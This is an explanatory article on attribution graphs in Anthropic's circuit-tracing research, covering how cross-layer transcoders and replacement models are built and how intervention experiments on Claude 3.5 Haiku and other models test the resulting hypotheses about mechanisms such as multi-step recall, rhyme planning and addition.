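# Attribution graphs as hypotheses in Anthropic's circuit-tracing research

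## What an attribution graph shows and why it is only a hypothesis

An attribution graph is a diagram of the intermediate steps that lead a language model from one prompt to one output. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the method in its present form in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build the graphs, with examples mostly from a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Both papers belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts.

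Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It might have memorized the answer from a similar sentence in its training data, or it might first identify the state as Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The graph for this prompt has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct link from Dallas to Austin, which suggests that both happen at once. But the researchers drew the graph from a second network, which they had trained to imitate part of Haiku, so the graph alone doesn't establish that Haiku itself uses the Texas step. How much doubt this leaves depends on how the imitation works.

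### Building the graph

Haiku is a transformer, like most current language models. It breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, for each one. Every layer adds to these vectors in two stages. Attention moves information between token positions, and then a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes the vector at each position separately, using units called neurons. The computation is hard to explain neuron by neuron because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. This probably happens because the model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons.

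The Anthropic papers therefore work with features instead. A feature is a learned unit that is active on few inputs and often corresponds to something a person can name, such as "Texas". The features come from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a network that researchers train to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers. At layer $\ell$ the CLT takes in the residual stream $x^{\ell}$ and computes the feature activations

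$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

where $W_{enc}^{\ell}$, the encoder, is a learned matrix with one row for the pattern that each feature responds to, and JumpReLU sets to zero every value below a threshold. The CLT then reconstructs the MLP output $y^{\ell}$ as

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The sum makes the transcoder cross-layer, because a feature at layer 3 contributes to the reconstructed output of layer 3 and of every later layer, through a separate decoder matrix $W_{dec}$ for each. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{y}$ and $y$, plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero most of the time. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which 88 on average are active on a given token; the largest for Haiku has 30 million, of which 235 on average are active. Nothing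 in this objective requires features to be meaningful to people. Researchers name them afterwards, largely from the texts on which each feature is most active.

Replacing a model's MLP layers with a trained CLT's reconstructions of their outputs produces the replacement model. It keeps the original attention layers, and its errors build up because the input to each layer already contains the mistakes of earlier layers. To correct for this when studying a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns (how strongly each position draws on each other position) and the scaling factors in its normalization steps, and hold both fixed. They also calculate the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction at every layer and position, and add that difference back as a constant. The result is the local replacement model,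 whose activations and outputs exactly match the original's on that prompt.

The freezing also makes the arithmetic simple. Once attention and normalization are fixed, the only nonlinear operation left is the threshold inside each feature, so the input to any feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The nodes of the graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the candidate output tokens, and the error nodes, which stand for the differences that the researchers added back. An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the value

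$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum over all paths from the source's output to the target's input through the residual stream and the frozen attention.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Dallas" feature has activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 onto a "Texas" feature. The edge between them is then 4 × 0.5 = 2. If an error node contributes 1 and nothing else contributes, the total input to "Texas" is 3. A third of that input is unexplained, because error nodes have no inputs of their own, so nobody can trace the 1 back to the prompt.

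Real graphs are far larger. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They first ignore the sign of each edge and calculate its share of the target node's total input. In the invented example, "Dallas" supplies two thirds of the input to "Texas" and the error node supplies one third. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the influence of its first node on its last by that route. If "Texas" supplied half the input to the output "Austin", then "Dallas" would have an influence of one third through "Texas". A node's total influence is the sum over all its paths to the output. The algorithm keeps the most influential nodes. With the default settings, pruning cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

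A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers simplify it further by hand. They group features that play the same role on the prompt into a supernode and treat it as one unit. For example, in a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with the acronym "DAG", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers combine them into one supernode because only the word's initial D matters here. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered the range of cases they needed. The simplified graph of Dallas, Texas and Austin therefore reflects a good deal of selection by both algorithms and people.

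### From the stand-in to the model

The local replacement model gives the same output as the original model, but this is not evidence for the graph. The researchers calculate the error terms by subtraction, which guarantees a perfect match for any CLT, however bad. Even if a CLT's features never became active, the outputs would still match, because the error nodes would supply the whole of every MLP output. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and departs from it as one moves away.

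The fit without the correction is more informative. Ameisen and colleagues ran the uncorrected replacement model for the 18-layer model on a varied set of short text prompts. With the largest CLT, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of them. This is a strict test because they kept only prompts on which the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence, which removes the easy tokens, and because one bad reconstruction anywhere in the network can spoil the final answer. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the figure comes from a small model and from short sequences like those in the CLT's training data, and advises researchers to check the fit again on any model and task they plan to make claims about.

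Reconstruction error, the part of the MLP outputs that the CLT fails to reproduce, was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. Haiku's CLT fits worse even though it has three times as many features, and the more striking claims are about Haiku. Later open-source work is in a similar range. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training CLTs, reaches an explained variance of about 0.7 to 0.8 on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

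One of these measures also can't be safely inferred from the other. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of several open models and trained a simple linear correction on top. These replacement models reconstructed the MLP outputs worse than transcoders did but came closer to the original models' predictions. They conclude that some of what a transcoder learns improves reconstruction without affecting behaviour. With a reconstruction error of 21.7%, the missing share of what matters to behaviour could therefore be lower or higher than 21.7%.

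Even if the fit were perfect, a CLT could reproduce every MLP output in its training data and still compute it differently, just as two programs can sort a list into the same order by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this, but hope that the risk is reduced by training the CLT on a broad range of text and requiring it to match the original at every layer, not just at the end. The second is a reasonable hope, since two sorting programs with identical memory after each step would probably be the same program. But a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, discusses this comparison and uses a toy network that computes absolute values to show that transcoders "can and do mechanistically diverge" anyway.

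There is reason to expect CLTs to diverge from the original model by skipping steps, because one CLT feature can write to many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from ordinary single-layer transcoders contains a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the CLT combines them all into features at layer 1. The CLT graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it is less faithful if the original model really does work through the chain. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports the same tendency in a toy model whose true workings the researchers knew. The CLT matched the toy model's behaviour but turned multi-step circuits into sums of single-step ones. If the CLT for Haiku has the same bias, the direct link from Dallas to Austin deserves more suspicion than the path through Texas.

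The labels researchers give to features can also be wrong. Small-number addition is a rare domain in which they can check a feature against every possible problem. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on text examples alone. For example, they had labelled a feature "a sum ending in 5" when it represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Such mistakes can make the interpretation of a graph wrong even if its edges are right, and they are harder to notice in domains less tidy than arithmetic.

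Outside critics have emphasized the dependence on a replacement model. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, compare it to a model organism in biology, because the explanation applies first to the replacement and to the original only as far as the replacement is faithful. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to the correction for each prompt. They think it partly defeats the purpose, which was to capture the mechanism rather than patch the replacement one input at a time.

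Both objections are consistent with what the two Anthropic papers claim for the graphs. Lindsey and colleagues write that researchers cannot use an attribution graph to draw conclusions about the underlying model with certainty, and that the graphs "provide hypotheses about mechanisms". Ameisen and colleagues say the same and add that researchers must validate these hypotheses by experiment. A typical hypothesis has the form "feature A activates feature B, which makes token X more likely", and researchers can test it by changing the activity of A in the original model and observing the effects. The path through Texas is therefore a hypothesis about Haiku that is specific enough for an experiment to disprove.

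### Why a source of hypotheses is worth having

Readers may reasonably ask why researchers do so much work to produce only a hypothesis. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that before researchers can draw any graphs, training a CLT for an open model with 9 billion parameters takes roughly 3,800 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip. Simpler tools exist, such as the linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect a given property in a model's activations. They could use one to look for "Texas" in Haiku without a CLT.

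Lindsey and colleagues answer that a researcher first has to think of looking for Texas. A probe may well be enough to test a hypothesis, but they expect that coming up with one will often be the hardest step, and that it will get harder as models become more capable. Every wrong guess also uses up an experiment, so the effort of guessing and the effort of testing multiply. They prefer to work from the bottom up, assuming as little as possible about the mechanism, and to put in a large effort once at the start. When the method works, they report, a trained researcher can then pick out the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within an hour or two.

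Their best example is a rhyming couplet. Haiku had to follow a line ending in "grab it", and it finished the next line with "rabbit". The graph led back to features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were already active at the line break, before the second line had begun. The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, finding a word that fit both the rhyme and the sense only when it reached the end of the line. Someone testing that idea with probes would have had little reason to look at the line break. This is still rather thin evidence for the approach in general. Lindsey and colleagues say they would not have guessed their mechanisms in advance, but they call this judgment subjective and say that they neither registered their expectations beforehand nor ran a blinded comparison.

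Researchers were using fast methods to suggest hypotheses and slower ones to check them before these papers. Neel Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, an earlier write-up of a project from his time at Anthropic, starts from activation patching. In that method, researchers copy one piece of internal activity from a run on one prompt into a run on a slightly different prompt and see whether the output flips. Each copy needs a separate run of the model. Attribution patching instead estimates the effect by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, which covers every possible copy with two forward runs and one backward run. Nanda estimated that this was about 30,000 times faster for patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

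Nanda called attribution patching exploratory rather than confirmatory, and recommended checking its best candidates with activation patching or a more rigorous method. Attribution patching makes a rough linear estimate of the original model, whereas an attribution graph is an exact account of a model that only roughly matches the original. Even so, Nanda's point about errors applies to both. He argued that when a method is used to find hypotheses, false negatives matter much more than false positives, because a later experiment can rule out a component that turns out not to matter, but nobody will test a component that the first method missed.

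## Testing a graph by intervening on the original model

A researcher needs an hour or two to read a graph, not counting the time to test it. Lindsey and colleagues say only that follow-up validation can take more time. Most of the work of testing is deciding which features to change in the original model, where in the network to change them, and by how much.

### From a graph to a prediction

The researcher starts with part of the graph, in which the nodes are claims about which features matter and the edges are claims about how they matter. If this part runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", then suppressing the "Dallas" features should lower the activity of the "Texas" features and make the answer "Austin" less likely. A good prediction also covers what should stay the same. The features that push the model to name a capital get their input mainly from the word "capital", so they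 should hardly change when the researcher suppresses the "Dallas" features.

The researcher fixes the labels and supernodes before measuring anything. Otherwise, they could see which features fell along with "Dallas", group those as "Texas" afterwards, and so guarantee that the prediction came true. Lindsey and colleagues report that they chose their labels and groupings first. They also say they tried to run validation experiments only after settling on a case study, which reduces the temptation to select cases where the experiments worked.

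Researchers can also use the connections between features to choose the prompt for the test. A May 2026 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a feature whose most strongly promoted tokens were almost all "green", which suggests the label "say green". Its downstream connections, however, ran to features for green as a hexadecimal colour code, the kind that web pages use, so the researchers predicted that suppressing it would affect the model's answer to a question about the hex value of green. When they suppressed it, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

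### Constrained patching

The next step is to change the feature inside the original model, which is harder when the feature comes from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). An ordinary transcoder feature writes to one layer, so a researcher can change its contribution there and run the rest of the model. A CLT feature writes to many layers, and an edge in the graph adds up the effects of several of these contributions, so changing only one would test only part of the edge.

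Ameisen and colleagues reject the alternative of adding the feature's changed contribution at every layer as the model runs, because this risks counting the effect twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature in layer 1 contributes 2 units to the MLP output of layer 2 and 2 units to that of layer 3. In the original model, layer 3 produces its 2 units because it detects the 2 units from layer 2. If a researcher adds 2 units at layer 2, layer 3 will therefore produce 2 more. If the researcher also adds the feature's 2 units at layer 3, the total is 6 when it should be 4. Over many layers, the excess could become large.

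Constrained patching avoids this by calculating all the changed MLP outputs before the new run begins. If the original run had MLP output $y^{\ell}$ at layer $\ell$, and feature $s$ had activation $a_s$ and writes to that layer along the vector $d_s^{\ell}$, then the new output is

$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M-1)\,a_s\,d_s^{\ell}$$

where $M$ is the steering factor. A factor of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the feature's contribution, and −1 reverses it. The researcher holds the MLP outputs at these values up to a chosen layer, the intervention layer, and lets the model compute everything after it in the normal way. In the invented example, layer 3 can no longer respond to layer 2, because the researcher has already set its output. Attention patterns also stay as they were in the original run, so these experiments can't detect an effect that works by changing what the model attends to.

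The intervention layer has to come before the end of the network. If the researcher fixed every MLP output, the model would have almost no chance to respond, so the experiment would not test its response. Fixing the outputs also overwrites knock-on effects within the fixed layers. Ameisen and colleagues describe an alternative, iterative patching, which preserves these effects by recalculating the features layer by layer. However, repeatedly encoding and decoding the features can cause cascading errors, and they consider the method less suitable for checking a particular edge because the change is less precise.

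The graph can help researchers choose the intervention layer, where the intervention ends. In the acronym example, where the 18-layer model has to write "DAG" for "Digital Analytics Group", the "Analytics" features act mostly through features such as "say _A" and "say DAG", which sit in layer 13 and beyond. Suppressing "Analytics" should therefore work about equally well for any intervention layer before 13 and less well after that, since a later intervention layer stops the acronym features from responding. Ameisen and colleagues steered each "Analytics" feature negatively at 10 times its activation, and a chart in *Circuit Tracing* shows that the interventions worked best when they ended before the layers with the acronym features. In most experiments, though, the researchers tried a range of intervention layers and used the one with the largest effect, so their reported effect sizes are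 best cases.

Finally, the researcher measures the activity of the other supernodes, as a fraction of its original level, and the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to the output because a changed word is easy to interpret without relying on feature labels, and because constrained patching guarantees some of the effects on features but none on the output.

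### How strongly to steer

To test whether a feature mattered, Ameisen and colleagues often had to give it a negative activation, because simply setting it to zero did not change the output meaningfully.

In the earlier invented example, "Texas" receives 2 units of input from "Dallas" and 1 from an error node, for a total of 3. Setting "Dallas" to 0 leaves "Texas" with an input of 1. If the threshold for "Texas" is 0.5, the feature stays active at a third of its former strength, and the model may still answer "Austin". Multiplying "Dallas" by −1 instead makes it contribute −2, so the total input falls to −1 and "Texas" switches off. The second experiment gives a clearer result only because it also cancels the input from the error node.

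Ameisen and colleagues suspect that something like this happens in the real model. They think that even when features play the roles the graph gives them, an experiment on those features captures only part of the mechanism. The size of the supernode also matters. In the acronym example, reversing "say _A" at a factor of −1 had only a minor effect on the output, while a factor of −5 had a visible one. The "say _A" supernode contains a single feature, compared with six in "say D_", and influences the output only indirectly. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of factors "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven".

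A feature's activation is never negative in an ordinary run, so multiplying it by a large negative factor such as −5 puts the model in a state that it wouldn't reach by itself. Adding features at many times their usual strength raises the same concern. Lindsey and colleagues faced this problem when they asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs suggested that one group of features, shared by the three languages, represented the operation "find the antonym". To test this, they suppressed the group and injected synonym features found on an English prompt asking for a synonym of "small".

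Haiku then gave a synonym in the right language each time. But the researchers had to inject the features at 6 times their activation on the synonym prompt, which they describe as an unnatural strength, and the answer switched from antonym to synonym at about 4 times. The switching point was fairly similar in all three languages, which supports the idea of a shared mechanism. But if these features alone carried the instruction to find a synonym, their normal activation should have been enough. The experiment shows that the features can redirect the answer, but not what else normally helps them do so. An intervention is hard to judge unless the report gives the multiplier used and, ideally, the one at which the effect appeared.

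### Dallas, Texas and Austin

The introductory example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, about the capital of the state containing Dallas, shows how several interventions can test different parts of one graph. Haiku gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. In the simplified graph, the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, with some help from features for the word "state". In parallel, "capital" activates a group that Lindsey and colleagues label "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" each promote "Austin" directly and through a group labelled "say Austin". "Dallas" also links directly to "say Austin", bypassing "Texas".

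The researchers first suppressed one supernode at a time with a factor of −2. Suppressing "Dallas" lowered "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. Suppressing "capital" lowered "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. This selectivity is more informative than the loss of the right answer, because interventions that simply damaged the model would probably have lowered all three.

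The new answers fit the graph as well. With "Dallas" suppressed, the most likely answers were Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), the capitals of New York and California. Haiku was still naming a state capital, but it no longer had the information about which state. With "say a capital" suppressed, it produced continuations that weren't capitals, the most likely of which was "Texas".

A strong enough intervention might still disrupt an answer regardless of which features it acts on. To control for this, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares each intervention with one on a random set of features from outside every labelled supernode, matched for size and distribution over layers. If intervening on the random set changes the answer just as much, the labels don't explain the original intervention's effect.

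Lindsey and colleagues dealt with the problem in another way, by predicting exactly which wrong answer would appear. They drew a second graph, for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found a group of "California" features where "Texas" had been. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed "Texas" and injected "California". If the "Texas" step really helps to select the capital, Haiku should now answer "Sacramento", although the prompt still says Dallas. It did so with a probability of 97%. They repeated the swap with features from four other prompts:

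| City in the other prompt | Features injected in place of "Texas" | Injection factor | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2 | Sacramento (97%) |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2 | Atlanta (78%) |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8 | Victoria (92%) |
| Shanghai | China | 8 | Beijing (66%) |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople (93%) |

Damaging the model would be very unlikely to produce the correct capital five times, so the swaps are good evidence that Haiku can look up the capital of whatever place these features represent. The swaps needed a factor of 8 for the three places that aren't American states, compared with 2 for the states. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for those three places may fit less naturally into the mechanism the prompt sets up, which seems plausible because the prompt asks about a state.

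The swaps reveal less about the shortcut. The "Dallas" features stayed active throughout, so the shortcut presumably kept promoting "Austin" but was overridden. Because the swaps reversed the "Texas" features and set the replacements to two to eight times their usual strength, they don't show how much the shortcut contributes when nobody intervenes. A later report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, written with researchers from other laboratories, describes both routes in a graph for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

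Parallel paths are easier to test when they start from different words. The 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". In its graph, one path starts from the name and promotes basketball, while another starts from "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the group of features at the start of each path, one group at a time. Each intervention affected the answer strongly and the other group comparatively little, as expected if the paths are parallel.

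### Planning a rhyme

The rhyming couplet is a harder test of the method than the Dallas example. A researcher could easily have guessed without a graph that Haiku might go from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but the couplet's graph suggested planning where the researchers had expected improvisation. In that graph, features for the sound of "grab it" activate the "rabbit" and "habit" features at the line break.

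Lindsey and colleagues first fixed the second line up to "His hunger was like a starving" and looked only at the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, "habit" became the most likely ending. When they replaced the features for the rhyming sound with features for words that rhyme with "ee", "chimpanzee" became the most likely ending, with a probability of 42%. They hadn't injected anything about chimpanzees, so Haiku must have selected a word to fit the new sound, as the graph implies.

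The researchers also tested where the planning happens. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature from another poem, repeating the intervention at different token positions. It made "green" a likely ending only when applied at the line break. This result is hard to reconcile with pure improvisation, because a model that chose its rhyme at the last moment should be easiest to influence then.

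A plan should also affect the words that lead up to the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and cut off the second line after "His hunger was", Haiku continued with "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit", so the words before the rhyme changed too. In another experiment, the researchers let Haiku write the whole second line and estimated the probabilities of its last word from 500 samples. Without intervention, about a third of the lines ended in "habit", about a third in "it", and 22% in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green", 73% of the lines ended in "green".

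To test whether this went beyond one couplet, the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. Most of the lines make some sense. For example, a poem about a bot named Claude whose responses were never flawed continued "who tried to be helpful and green". In another poem, injecting "rabbit" led to a line about "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

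The 70% measures how often Haiku follows a plan it has been given. There is weaker evidence about how often it makes one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They can't tell whether Haiku wasn't planning in the others or whether the CLT lacked features for the words it had planned. The factors in the couplet experiments were also high, commonly 10 or 15, compared with 2 for the swap from Texas to California. The best-supported claim is therefore that Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme in advance and writes towards it.

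### Adding 36 and 59

The addition experiments show that a test can support the outline of a mechanism while one of its details fails. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path computes the last digit of the answer and another computes its approximate size. On the first path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed a feature that works like an entry in a lookup table and promotes sums ending in 5. The second path combines rough values, such as a number near 30 and a number near 59, into a sum near 92, and the two paths together identify the answer as 95.

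Ameisen and colleagues reversed one supernode at a time, with a factor of −1. Reversing "ends in 6" or "ends in 9" suppressed the whole last-digit path and left the path for size mostly intact. Reversing the rough values did the opposite. These results agree with the graph and show the same kind of selectivity as the Dallas experiments.

The wrong answers are harder to explain. Haiku confidently answered 98 when "ends in 6" was suppressed, and 91 when "ends in 9" was suppressed. The 98 could be explained if the path for size still supplied the 90 and Haiku, without the 6, added the 9 to itself to get 18, and so a final 8. By the same reasoning, Haiku should have added 6 to itself in the second experiment and answered 92. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that such numerology "must be taken with a grain of salt". If they had run only the first experiment, its result would have looked like striking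 confirmation of this explanation. The separation of the two paths is still consistent with both results, because it never depended on which wrong digit would appear.

Swapping one lookup feature for another gave a cleaner test. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in academic citations, where no sum is visible. One citation is to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and Haiku correctly predicts the year, 1995. Volume 1 appeared around 1960, so the year is the volume number plus 1959, and the last digit again comes from 6 + 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, which should give a final digit of 8, Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

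## How much a passed test proves

When the researchers suppressed "Dallas" in Haiku, "Texas" weakened, "say Austin" weakened and the answer changed, all as the graph predicted. Some of these results are weaker evidence than others, because the method makes them almost certain in advance.

### Agreement that is built in

An intervention changes what a feature writes, and because attention patterns stay fixed, the change travels along the same linear paths that the graph's edges sum. In the earlier invented example, "Dallas" supplied 2 of the 3 units of input to "Texas", so removing "Dallas" takes about 2 units away from "Texas" in the original model too. This would happen even with a badly trained CLT, because the researchers measure "Texas" with the CLT's own encoder.

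Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are almost bound to confirm such direct effects. Confirmation is guaranteed if the intervention layer is the target feature's own layer, because there is no MLP in between that could respond differently. They write that the experiments really test the knock-on effects. Suppose that A excites B, B excites C, and C makes token X more likely. Suppressing A weakens B almost automatically, but C weakens and X becomes less likely only if the original model responds to a weaker B as the graph predicts.

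Even the fall in "say Austin" was partly built in, because "Dallas" has a direct link to it as well as the path through "Texas". Likewise, the simplified graph has no edge from "Dallas" to "say a capital", so a direct effect between them was unlikely from the start, and some of the experiment's selectivity was built in too. Indirect effects could still have reduced that selectivity, but they largely didn't. The new answers are better evidence, because the layers after the intervention could have produced something else.

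Reporting the intervention layer with the largest effect weakens the evidence from the output. In the acronym experiments, the largest effect meant the largest fall in the right answer, so the researchers chose the layer by the one outcome that the method doesn't guarantee. An effect that holds across many intervention layers is more convincing than one that appears at a single layer, but the maximum alone doesn't show which kind it is.

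Ameisen and colleagues also call their validation "very coarse". They usually change a whole supernode at once and check whether other features and outputs go up or down, but not by how much. If a graph gives one path ten times the influence of another, this test would pass just as easily if the two paths mattered equally. They write that, ideally, researchers could predict how changing any feature at any layer would affect any other feature.

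### Measurements across whole graphs

Ameisen and colleagues tested graphs in bulk, without picking features by hand. On 20 prompts, they set every feature in the graph to zero, one at a time, and compared how much each downstream feature changed with the influence shown in the graph. The Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.72, so the graphs were fairly good at ranking which features would be affected most.

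The guaranteed effects probably inflate this figure. Each intervention covered the feature's own layer and the next two, and the model's MLPs could not respond within those layers. Ameisen and colleagues refer readers to their discussion of guaranteed effects, but they report one correlation for all pairs of features and no separate one for pairs whose outcome was not guaranteed. The comparison also ignores signs, so a pair can count as agreement even if the graph shows A exciting B and removing A makes B stronger. On the other hand, a CLT feature can write to many layers and the intervention changed only three, so it may have missed real effects that the graph includes, which would lower the figure.

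Effects on the output are harder to explain this way. On a sample of 20 prompts, the researchers measured how much removing each feature changed the next-token probabilities, and compared three predictors of that change. The feature's influence over all paths predicted it best, followed by the direct edge from the feature to the output, and then the feature's activation. Counting the indirect paths should not have improved the prediction if only direct effects were real.

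Another experiment compared the whole local replacement model with the original model. The researchers made the same change in both, for example to a feature in an early layer, and compared the resulting changes in activity at each later layer. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalized mean squared error about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 1 means two changes point in the same direction, and 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. Even with the sizes matched as well as possible, that angle would leave an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the error at this layer seems to come from the difference in direction.

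The errors compound over further layers. The predicted direction gradually becomes less accurate, and the predicted size can be wrong by a very large amount. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalization causes the errors in size, because the original model rescales its activity after a change and the local replacement model doesn't. Larger CLTs, which reconstruct the MLP outputs better, were if anything slightly less faithful on this test.

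The researchers note that these results seem at odds with the success of so many interventions in their case studies. The discrepancy is plausibly due in part to how coarse the case studies are. Haiku can switch from "Austin" to "Sacramento" as predicted even if the replacement model would get most of the detailed activity along the way wrong. A claim about features a few layers apart therefore deserves more trust than a claim about a long chain, unless someone has tested the chain's links separately.

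### Missing steps and invented ones

An intervention can also succeed when the graph leaves out part of the mechanism. In the earlier analogy (Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to Denmark), the graph from single-layer transcoders also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of feature reinforce each other. The CLT graph contains no such exchange. Its paths from prompt to output have an average length of 2.3, compared with 3.7 for the single-layer transcoders. Suppressing "Copenhagen" should make the answer "Denmark" less likely whether or not the original model uses the chain, so a successful test would confirm that "Copenhagen" matters without showing how many steps its influence takes. Testing the chain would require interrupting it in the middle, where the CLT graph has nothing to intervene on.

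*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* traces this tendency to the penalty that keeps most features inactive during training. Once an early feature is active, letting it write to later layers adds little to the penalty, whereas activating another feature in a later layer adds more. Training therefore favours a single feature that produces the result directly. The researchers built a two-layer network that computes whether exactly one of *a* and *b* is true and exactly one of *c* and *d* is true. The first layer computes partial results and the second combines them. The CLT reproduced every output exactly without any active feature in the second layer, although the network can't compute the answer without its second-layer neuron. Only an intervention on a part that the graph omits would have revealed the mistake.

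The researchers found a similar disagreement in Gemma-2-2B, which has memorized the MIT software licence and continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In the CLT graph, this looks like pure memorization. In the graph from single-layer transcoders, general features for lists of present-tense verbs also contribute to the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote "selling", and the same test on a licence they had invented gave a similar result. This favours the single-layer transcoders' account, but nobody knows the true mechanism, and the researchers accept that the CLT could be right.

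A transcoder can also learn a mechanism that the original network doesn't have. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) explains how this happens in the absolute-value network mentioned earlier. The network handles each number in a list separately, and a transcoder trained on random lists learns to do the same. But when one particular list, three 1s followed by zeros, made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder also learned a feature that detected this list and produced the whole output at once, because training favors one active feature over three. The original network has no such unit, yet subtracting the feature's contribution from the network's output would still lower the output for that list, as a graph containing the feature would predict.

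Olah's possible remedy is to train the transcoder to match the Jacobian of the original MLP, the matrix that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The extra training penalty is

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$$

In the original network, each output depends only on its own input. The memorizing feature makes three outputs depend on all three inputs, so the penalty discourages it. In the toy example, the penalty removed the feature but left some others slightly distorted. Olah calls the work very preliminary and doubts that an exact match would be desirable in a real model, where concepts that share neurons blur the Jacobian.

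### Tests on other models

Anthropic hasn't released Haiku's weights, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on it. The closest follow-up on planning is *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), which used the open-source library circuit-tracer on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The study isn't fully independent, since Ameisen works at Anthropic and Hanna did the work in the company's fellowship programme. Its standard for planning is stricter than finding a feature for a future word. The feature must also cause the model to produce that word (forward planning) and to write a context that leads up to it (backward planning).

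In a simple case, the model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the next word will be "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" that were active before the model produced the article, and removing them made "an" less likely. On prompts the model had got wrong, multiplying such features by 5 made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features didn't help.

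To address the problem of built-in effects, the researchers then repeated the intervention with all the other features frozen, so that the "accountant" features could act only directly. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the features now hurt as often as it helped. Much of the original effect must therefore have passed through other features, which matches the graph. The correlation of 0.72 has no comparison of this kind.

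The evidence for planning was weaker in rhyming couplets. Hanna and Ameisen reversed the features for a rhyme at the end of the first line and injected those for a different rhyme. The larger models then used the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, while the largest normally rhymes about 60% of the time. This suggests forward planning, but the models showed little backward planning, in which the words before the rhyme prepare for it. When the researchers cut off the last word and let the steered model finish the line, it reached the new rhyme about as often from its original line as from the line it had written under steering. In Haiku, by contrast, suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. The two findings are compatible because the models differ and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increases with size, but the Haiku result doesn't extend to language models in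 general.

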